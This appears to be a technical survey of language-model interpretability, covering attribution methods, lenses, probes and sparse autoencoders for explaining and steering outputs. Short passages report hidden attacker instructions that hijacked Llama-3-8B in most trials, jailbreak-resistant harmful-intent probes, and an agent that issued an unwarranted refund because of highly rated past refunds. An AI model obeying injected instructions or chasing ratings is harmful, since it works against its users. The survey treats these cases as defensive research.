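# Using the internals of language models to explain and control their outputs

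## What it means to explain or control an output

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. To generate text, a program picks a piece, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions fit a very large body of text, so developers can build a working model without writing or understanding the rules behind its predictions. Interpretability researchers try to understand how the trained model computes them, either to explain why it produced a given output or to change what it produces.

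Researchers differ on how closely explanation and control are linked. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as more precise control. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnosis from intervention and argues that earlier surveys often failed to distinguish them clearly. Separating them is the safer starting point, since a correct explanation may offer no practical way to change the output.

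### From text to the next token

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The transformer, the standard design for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. First comes an attention block, a set of attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give the current token and every earlier one, and brings over a weighted mix of information from those positions. Then a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. For one token at layer *l*:

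h_l = h_(l−1) + (attention result) + (feed-forward result)

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers add to the vector without overwriting it, so a later layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

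Only the last position has access to the whole text, so the model uses that position's final vector to predict the next token. It takes the dot product of this vector with a readout vector for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The program then usually samples a token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same prompt can yield different answers.

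An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A *component* is a part of the network that adds its own result to the stream, such as an attention head, a feed-forward block or a single neuron inside that block. Researchers disagree about whether these are the right parts to study. Sharkey and colleagues warn that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a behaviour can depend on few neurons. A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations. Many methods assume that moving an activation along a certain direction corresponds to more or less of some concept, such as positive sentiment.

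The *logit difference* is the logit of one token minus the logit of another. Raising *e* to this difference gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A difference of 2 makes the first token about seven times as likely as the second, and a difference of 5 makes it about 148 times as likely. A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

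### Three links

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a chain from input to hidden state to output. Its experiments include an example of each of the three links that can be studied: input to hidden state, hidden state to output, and input to output.

- **Output to input.** Which parts of the text did the output depend on? The researchers delete a phrase from a question, such as "Hint: B", and record whether the answer changes.
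- **Output to activation.** Which internal states did it depend on? They run the model on "Rome is the capital of", copy an activation from that run into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and record the new prediction.
- **Activation to input.** What kind of text produces a given internal state? If a direction is strongly present on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", then "city names" is a reasonable description of it.

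A direction that responds to city names may still have no effect on the model's answer, so finding what a direction responds to is not enough to explain an output. An activation may also have a large effect on the answer even though no one has described what it represents. Researchers also trace outputs to training documents, which tells us more about the model's history than about how it computes its answer to one prompt. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that tracing outputs to inputs, components or training data relies on the same few techniques, mainly perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

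### What each use demands

An explanation should first of all be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. In the United States, for example, a creditor who refuses a loan must by law state the principal reasons. If a model made the decision, a plausible list of reasons that doesn't match the model's actual basis misleads the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns faithfulness into a prediction test. The explanation implies how much the output would move under some intervention, the researcher carries out the intervention, and the predicted and measured changes must agree within a set tolerance. The paper also requires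 the intervention to resemble something the model met in training, because otherwise the result may only show how the model reacts to strange inputs.

Reasonable tests of an explanation can contradict each other. Suppose a model rates "The film was not dull, it was superb" as positive with probability 0.9, and one explanation picks out "superb" while another picks out "not". Keeping only "superb" leaves the probability at 0.9, and deleting it lowers the probability to 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives 0.5, and so does deleting it. "Superb" therefore scores better on a test of sufficiency, which measures whether the chosen word alone supports the prediction, while "not" scores better on a test of comprehensiveness, which measures how far the probability falls without the word. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of these two standard tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes,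 can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

How complete an explanation has to be also depends on its purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that passes may include redundant parts, while a minimal one may omit parts that matter only on rare inputs. That omission is easier to accept when tracing one wrong answer than when vouching for a model's behaviour in general. People also have to be able to understand the explanation, and a variable's label can mislead them even when its measured effect on the output is correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled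 "sports" that also encodes gender.

Control, unlike explanation, is judged by whether it produces the intended change, does so reliably across prompts, and leaves the rest of the output alone. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to steer four small models towards topics such as coffee, chess and yoga on 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how often the topic appeared and whether the text remained grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Success varied across topics and models. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal at the level of single tokens. After "He is my", an intervention from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend".

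None of these criteria for control requires understanding the intervention. A vector that reliably makes a model more polite controls it well even if nobody knows why the vector works.

### A case in which explanation and control coincide

Take a model whose final state has just two numbers, h = (2, 1), and ask why it prefers token A to token B. Let A have the readout vector (2, 0) and B the vector (−1, 1). Subtracting gives w = (3, −1), and the logit difference is

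w · h = 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 6 − 1 = 5.

This is already an explanation. The first number contributes 6 in favour of A and the second contributes 1 against it, which accounts for the full total of 5. The total can also be split by component. If the embedding supplied (1, 0), an attention head (0, 2) and a feed-forward block (1, −1), their contributions are 3, −2 and 4, which also add up to 5.

The vector w also determines the effect of any intervention on h, since changing h by d changes the logit difference by exactly w · d. Setting the first number to zero removes its contribution of 6 and leaves a difference of −1, so B now has the higher logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which divides up a prediction relative to some reference, from a causal effect, which is the change produced by an outside intervention. Here, with zero as the reference, the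 two are the same number.

A number's contribution to the output is different from its leverage over the output, however. If h were (2, 0), the second number would contribute nothing, but raising it by 1 would still lower the logit difference by 1. Controlling the output therefore requires w itself, including its entries for numbers that are zero in h, because a list of contributions shows only what mattered for this particular output.

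We can also use w to compute the smallest change to h that removes the preference for A. This change is parallel to w and equals (−1.5, 0.5), which moves h to (0.5, 1.5). The table adds a third token, C, to the vocabulary.

| Token | Readout vector | Logit at (2, 1) | Logit at (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| C | (−2, 2) | −2 | 2 |

A and B are now tied, as intended, but C has gone from the least likely token to the most likely. The calculation was exact for A and B but did not include C. Park and colleagues observed the same kind of unintended effect in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They added a vector to the state just before the readout to shift probability from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". During the shift, a good deal of probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

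### Why real models depart from this case

The additive part of the example carries over to real models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how models label sentences when the prompt contains a few labelled examples. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Gao and Gao split the preference for the correct label into contributions from every component, and the sum matched the model's actual preference with an average error of 0.045. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of the average preference of 0.68. But Gao and Gao call the sum "an accounting identity" that does not test faithfulness, because it credits whichever component wrote last. The heads that fetch the right label are in earlier layers. When Gao and Gao flipped the class of a sentence in the prompt, these heads directly contributed about a quarter of the resulting change. In a separate experiment,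 copying the outputs of twenty of these heads from the altered run reproduced sixty percent of the change. Much of the heads' influence passes through later components, so a calculation on the final state cannot reveal it.

Those later components are also nonlinear, so their output is not proportional to their input. A neuron may stay at zero until its input passes a threshold, in which case the effect of a small change to the input doesn't predict the effect of a large one. Attention weights also change as the activations change. Even the last step is not quite linear, because the model rescales the final state to a standard size before the readout. Zhang and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their equations for simplicity. In the example, dividing h by its root mean square of 1.58 turns the logit difference of 5 into 3.16. Doubling h would double the difference in the linear model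 but has no effect on it once h is rescaled.

Because of redundancy, a component may also contribute a great deal to an output and still be dispensable, if other components make up for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports backup heads in the small model GPT-2 that look unimportant until the main heads are removed.

Madsen and colleagues tried to restore the simple case by designing a model, Steerling-8B, with a module just before the readout that expresses the state as a sum of labelled concepts plus a remainder. Each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and the remainder's, and a user can turn a concept up or down at the same place where its contribution is measured. On benchmarks, the model scores within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The exact sum covers only this last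 stage, and they do not claim that the layers before it are understandable. Most language models have no such module, so researchers have to find the relevant directions after training and test them.

### Changing outputs without looking inside

Most people who want a different output try to get it without looking at the model's activations. Prompting changes the input by adding an instruction or examples. After a dozen lines in which pleasant sentences are labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", Gao and Gao's models label a new sentence correctly, although the labels are arbitrary and no weights have changed. The effect lasts only while the prompt is present. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. It changes the weights, so the effect persists, but it requires data and computation and can alter behaviour that the examples did not cover.

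Neither technique requires or provides an explanation of why the model answered as it did. But internal methods still have to control outputs at least as well as these techniques do. In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, plain prompting worked better than intervening on activations, which often made the text less coherent.

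## Choosing the output to explain and tracing it to the input

Every method for tracing an output to the input works on a number, so the researcher first has to turn the output into one. Call this number the target, F. Suppose a chatbot reads a museum's web page and replies "It opens at 9." If the question is why it wrote "9" and not "10", F can be the logit difference between those two tokens. If the question concerns the whole sentence, F is usually its log-probability:

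F = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the reply, and y_<t is the part of the reply before it. To compute F, a program feeds the finished reply back through the model and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, without generating new text. Because the sum has more terms for longer sentences, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses the average per token instead.

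The log-probability of a fixed sentence can fall even when the model still gives the same information. For example, if an edit to the prompt leads the model to write "The doors open at 9", the log-probability of "It opens at 9" falls. Researchers can avoid this by sampling many replies and taking an average score, such as the share that give the right time. That takes far more computation, and it explains what the model tends to write, not why it wrote a particular reply. Researchers can also choose targets other than a sentence or an average score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) traces a single logit, the whole next-token distribution and the model's uncertainty separately, since a word may make a model more certain without changing its first choice.

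### Why this and not that

An explanation of why a model wrote "barking" depends on which alternative it is compared with. After "Can you stop the dog from", the word "dog" is a reason to write "barking" rather than "crying", while "from" is a reason to write "barking" rather than "bark". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) reports that explanations without a contrast usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction. A contrast removes the support that both candidates share. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), an input token's score for a logit difference is its score for the first candidate minus its score for the second, so a token that adds 3 to both logits scores 0. A log-probability also contains a contrast, because the softmax compares the chosen token with the entire vocabulary.

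The input needs a contrast too. "The model used this sentence" means that the output would have differed without it, so the researcher has to decide whether "without it" means deleting the sentence, masking it or replacing it with another.

For real errors, a suitable pair of tokens is often hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. The target was the first token at which the answer went wrong, and the contrast was a likely alternative that set it right. Four language models proposed the target token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two of them agreed. They found a clean pair for only 17 percent of failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, and for 41 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the highest rate of the four. The method excluded any failure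 that no single replacement token could fix.

Choosing what to explain is even harder for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The GAIA2 inputs averaged about 12,400 tokens, and a single action can contain several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline assistant that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from the customer's request. Attributing the whole action mixes these sources together, so the researchers construct a separate contrast for each question. For the reservation number, they compare the action with the same action without a commitment to that number.

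An action can also need explaining when it isn't an error. In an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method gives the model the agent's history piece by piece and measures how much each piece raises the log-probability of the refund. It traced the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The researchers tested the method on only eight trajectories, which they constructed themselves.

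### Gradients

The gradient of F with respect to a token's embedding x_i gives the rate at which F changes as each number in the embedding changes. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

A_i = x_i · ∇_(x_i) F

Gradient times input takes little compute, because one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for all tokens. It gives the exact contributions in a linear model, but language models are nonlinear, so the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes and can be zero even where the input matters a great deal. For example, let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how strongly two pieces of evidence are present, and let F = a + b − ab, which equals 1 if either is fully present. When both are fully present, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the same holds for b. Gradient times input therefore gives both a score of 0, although F would fall from 1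 to 0 if both were removed.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the slope along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_(x_i) F(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b both equal t. The slope for a is therefore 1 − t, which averages ½. Each piece of evidence gets ½, and the scores add up to the full change in F, as they always do with this method. The drawbacks are that the scores depend on the chosen reference, every point on the path needs a backward pass, and most of those points correspond to no actual text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with five points as ways of measuring the influence of one reasoning step on another. The results were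 similar, though integrated gradients did slightly better and required much more computation.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtains scores that add up to the full change from two forward passes and one backward pass. The first forward pass uses the original prompt, and the second replaces the tokens under study with an end-of-text token. The backward pass uses the slope of the line joining the two forward passes instead of the slope at one point. For a function h of one number u, this slope is (h₁ − h₀)/(u₁ − u₀). Where the model multiplies two quantities that both change, the method splits their joint effect equally, so each piece of evidence in the example above again gets ½.

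Liang and colleagues tested these scores on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning problems with Qwen3-8B. They masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the log-probability of the response fell. DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight hidden items, even though DeltaTrace recovered more of the sentences containing those items. With two items, DeltaTrace's highest-scoring tenth of tokens covered 67 percent of this evidence, against 46 percent for FlashTrace. A method that finds more of the relevant evidence can therefore still be worse at finding the text on which the response depends.

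### Two documents with the same answer

Gradients concern small changes to embeddings, but a person editing a prompt adds or removes whole words, sentences or documents. Leave-one-out ablation measures such a removal directly. Let N be the set of n sources in the prompt, and let v(S) be the target when only the sources in S are present. The score of source i is

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages the effect of adding source i over every order in which the sources could enter the prompt:

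φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

Suppose documents A and B both give the museum's opening time. The model answers correctly when it has at least one of them (v = 1) and fails when it has neither (v = 0). Removing just one document leaves v at 1, so leave-one-out gives each document 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. Whichever document is added first raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½.

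| Case | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Loss from deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document suffices | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Only A matters | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Shapley values of ½ each explain the answer better than leave-one-out scores of 0, because they account for the whole effect and separate the two useful documents from an irrelevant one, which would also get 0 from leave-one-out. The leave-one-out score is the right number for deciding whether to delete one document, since deleting A alone does not change the answer. The Shapley value would be misleading for that decision because it is also ½ when deleting either document destroys the answer.

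However, a leave-one-out score is valid for only one deletion. Once A is gone, B's score rises from 0 to 1, so deleting every document with a score of 0 loses the answer. Anyone who wants to delete several documents has to test that exact combination.

Testing each document alone would also distinguish duplicates from documents that are both necessary. For each sentence, Qian and colleagues compute the fall in log-probability when it is missing and the difference between its effect alone and that of the full context, then add the two. Keeping the two numbers separate is more informative, because in a prompt with only A and B, the sum for A is log p(answer | A) − log p(answer | B), which is 0 in both the first and second rows of the table.

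Exact Shapley values soon take too much computation, because ten documents have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search engine's answer, avoids this problem. It has a language model rate how well each source supports each key point, then computes exact Shapley values from the ratings. The credit therefore reflects how well the model rated each source's support, rather than the effect of removing the source.

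### ContextCite and its successors

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way to score long contexts. They split the context into sentences, remove each one with probability ½, and compute the probability p of the original response given what remains. After repeating this with different random selections, they fit a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

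Here v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

The museum documents show where a linear model fails. The best fit to v itself, without the penalty, has b = ¼ and a weight of ½ for each document. It predicts that deleting one document lowers v by ½, but the deletion actually leaves v unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking the model's predictions on a few held-out removals before trusting its weights.

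The ContextCite paper tested faithfulness in two ways, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries, with responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The first test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. The second removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed scores correctly ranked the effects of these removals. With scores computed from 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient size, average attention weights and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

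Both tests use the same kind of deletion as the method itself, and deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco.", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. *ICE* (2026) finds that the measured faithfulness of an explanation depends on how the tester removes or replaces text.

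ContextCite's scores also differ from citations in the ordinary sense. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence can score high without supporting the answer. If the model learned a fact in training, a sentence that states the fact can score near zero.

Later work has mostly reduced the compute required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which scores a source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from every head. The weights come from random removals on 2,000 training examples, which together take about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and the scores are about as faithful as those from many removals. *TracLLM* (2025) extended response tracing to long contexts, for uses such as investigating an attack after it happens.

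The method for auditing agents by Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues does not use the acting model at all. It uses small open models to compute gradients on the recorded history and combines these with a measure of relevance to the auditor's question. With Granite 3.3-2B as the small model, the reciprocal of the true source's rank averaged 0.69, against 0.49 for ContextCite and 0.45 for leave-one-out. With Qwen3.5-2B the advantage was negligible, and leave-one-out ranked the true source first more often, in 45 percent of cases against 38 percent for the new method. Such scores help an auditor find where the information in an action came from, but the paper acknowledges that they are not evidence of what the acting model computed.

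### Pruning the context

If attribution identifies the text an answer depends on, a user can keep that text, drop the rest and ask again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, which mixes the relevant documents with distracting ones, and Natural Questions, which supplies a Wikipedia article. The model first answered from the full context. ContextCite then scored the sentences, and the model answered again from the highest-scoring part. The answers improved on both datasets, but the method required 256 extra model runs per question. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, AT2 improved answers more than ContextCite did with 32 removals, and AT2's scoring of the context took less than one extra run.

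Pruning the input to the text behind a wrong answer can lead to a right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If the model relied on the wrong passage, pruning keeps that passage and probably the error. Pruning removes the distraction when the model found the right passage but misread it among distracting material. The improvement suggests that the second kind of error is common enough to matter.

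A high score means that a piece of text strongly influenced the output, but that text may be what the user should delete. In one experiment, attackers' instructions hidden in the context succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of them, so automatically pruning low-scoring text would have kept it. Tan and colleagues found that masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop a model from choosing its wrong token. This helps users find the part of a prompt to rewrite, but avoiding one wrong token does not guarantee a correct answer.

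In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026), answer quality on a question-answering dataset declined as pruning reduced the context from half to a tenth of the original. When summaries replaced the passages, the summaries supported 86 percent of the model's citations, but the original passages supported only 12 percent. These figures come from an automatic checker that no one has calibrated against human judgement.

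### Attribution over reasoning steps

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer. Each step is part of the output but also becomes input for everything that follows. Suppose a document mentions a birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we trace the second sentence while holding the first fixed, we may attribute nothing to the document, because the age follows from the first sentence.

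The remedy is to trace the second sentence to the first, and the first to the document. If a matrix W holds the direct influence of each piece of text on each later piece, then W² holds the influence that passes through one intermediate piece, and the total influence is W + W² + W³ + …. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through a graph of these direct influences and reports more faithful scores than direct attribution. The calculation assumes that influence passes on proportionally, which may not be true in a nonlinear model.

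*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations between users, agents and tools. When the true source was two links back, direct attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20 percent of sources, while recursive tracing credited more than 50 percent at every depth. On the TauBench dataset, recursion raised the share of sources found from 40 to 77 percent even with a scorer that only compares the meanings of texts. So part of the gain comes from following the conversation in order, which requires no information about the model's internals.

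Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, scores how much each sentence of the question and each reasoning step affects every later step. It deletes them in turn and uses a linear model to convert the changes in the later steps' log-probabilities into scores. Each deletion needs only one forward pass, which measures the effect on all later steps. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-ranked steps, up to 20 percent of the text before a given step, and measured the area under the curve of log-probability losses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the area for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 231 with AttriCoT and 196 with the closest existing method. Rankings were much worse when the model ranked its own steps, with an area of 89, or 107 with a worked example in the prompt. AttriCoT did best in nearly all combinations of four models and five datasets.

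*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses an average over samples as its target, generating many continuations and measuring how a sentence changes the answers they reach. Sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty had more influence than sentences that compute or recall a fact. This result probably depends on the choice of target. Deleting a calculation from a finished text makes the next line improbable, but a model generating a new continuation can redo the calculation, much as it can use document B when A is missing.

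### What happens between input and output

Two models could add 36 and 59 in different ways, one by recalling a stored result and the other by adding the digits and carrying. Deleting either number would ruin both models' answers, so the attribution to the input could be identical even though they compute the sum differently. *ICE* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which concerns whether the chosen tokens affect the prediction, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from inside the model.

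The failures that Tan and colleagues studied illustrate this limit. For most errors in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent, the input scores revealed a recognisable pattern, usually too little weight on a relevant word. In one case, a small model used a comma although the prompt forbade commas, and the word "commas" in the prompt had no noticeable effect against using one. Many mathematics errors remained unexplained. For example, after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", a model preferred "0" as the next digit, but the correct digit was "1". Scores for the base and the exponent cannot show which step of the calculation went wrong.

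In another case, the same model was instructed to begin its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The input scores showed that this instruction counted strongly against "First", yet "First" still led by 5.25 logits. Tan and colleagues had to follow the scores through the layers to find where it took the lead. The bracket's support grew sharply at layer 16, but several large contributions between layers 18 and 23 put "First" ahead.

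## Reading what activations represent

After finding the layer at which a wrong token becomes the model's top prediction, researchers still need to work out what information the activations there carry. They have four main tools for this, which differ in where the concepts come from. With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A lens uses the words in the model's own vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from many activations, and someone has to name the features afterwards. The fourth approach uses the network's own neurons as the units, so it requires no extra training.

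### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from an activation h whether some property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs them through the language model and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. Training adjusts only the probe's weight vector w and bias b, not the language model. The vector w gives a direction for the property, and the trained probe estimates the probability that a new text has it. Researchers usually check the probe's accuracy on texts that were not used in training, preferably texts of a different kind.

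In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a demanding test of this sort. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the open model Gemma 2 9B. In the 4,046 training examples, some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply, and some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe at layer 20 reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test.

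A probe can also score well by detecting the wrong property. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' data, some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could have separated the two groups by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed the flaw and balanced the formatting across the groups before training the final probes.

### Lenses

A probe detects only the property its designer had in mind. A lens avoids this restriction by translating an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest version, the logit lens, treats an intermediate state as though it were the final one:

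logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the matrix of readout vectors and norm is the rescaling that precedes the readout. The logit lens needs no training. It works well in the last few layers, where the state is already close to its final form. Earlier layers encode information differently, so the list often makes no sense. The tuned lens, a variant, trains a linear map for each layer so that the reading matches the model's eventual output.

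Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It relies on how small changes at one layer affect the final states:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text, all token positions t in them, and for each t the same position and every later one, t′. Each entry of the matrix J_l is the average rate at which one number in the final state changes with one number at layer l. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

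Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this method is the logit lens. Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from how it uses the concept in one particular text. Because the average includes later positions, the list can contain words the model might write later as well as candidates for the next token.

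In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it switched to the rest of "crookedly". The tuned lens is less useful for finding such intermediate results, because it tends to give the final output even at earlier layers.

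To check the lens's readings, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the Soccer direction in the activations for the Rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it can show only concepts that have a single token. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences, are not limited to single-token concepts.

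In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improvement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Very noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also filters out spurious tokens and changes how the backward pass computes gradients, using a technique from another variant called the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They present the work as preliminary.

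### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many concepts have no single word, and a researcher may not think of them in advance. Studying neurons one at a time is also difficult because, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, a single neuron can respond to a mix of concepts. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

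Suppose a layer has only two activations but the model uses three features. The model can store the features as directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C |
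|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature causes no trouble, two weaken each other, and three cancel out. *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* argues that if features are rarely active, the network can avoid a loss in performance despite this interference. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so nearly every case resembles the first row. Real layers also have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for many directions that are almost perpendicular and interfere much less than these three. On this view, a network that shares space does better than one that drops useful features. But sharing makes individual numbers harder to interpret. The first number in the example rises with A and falls with both B and C, so a researcher who studies it alone finds a mixture of unrelated things.

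A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on z:

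L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

S(z) may be the number of non-zero entries in z or the sum of their sizes, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few features. In the example, a successful SAE would learn the three directions and turn (1, 0) into z = (1, 0, 0). The SAE trains on activations from ordinary text, usually hundreds of millions to billions of tokens. This data needs no labels, so the features come without names.

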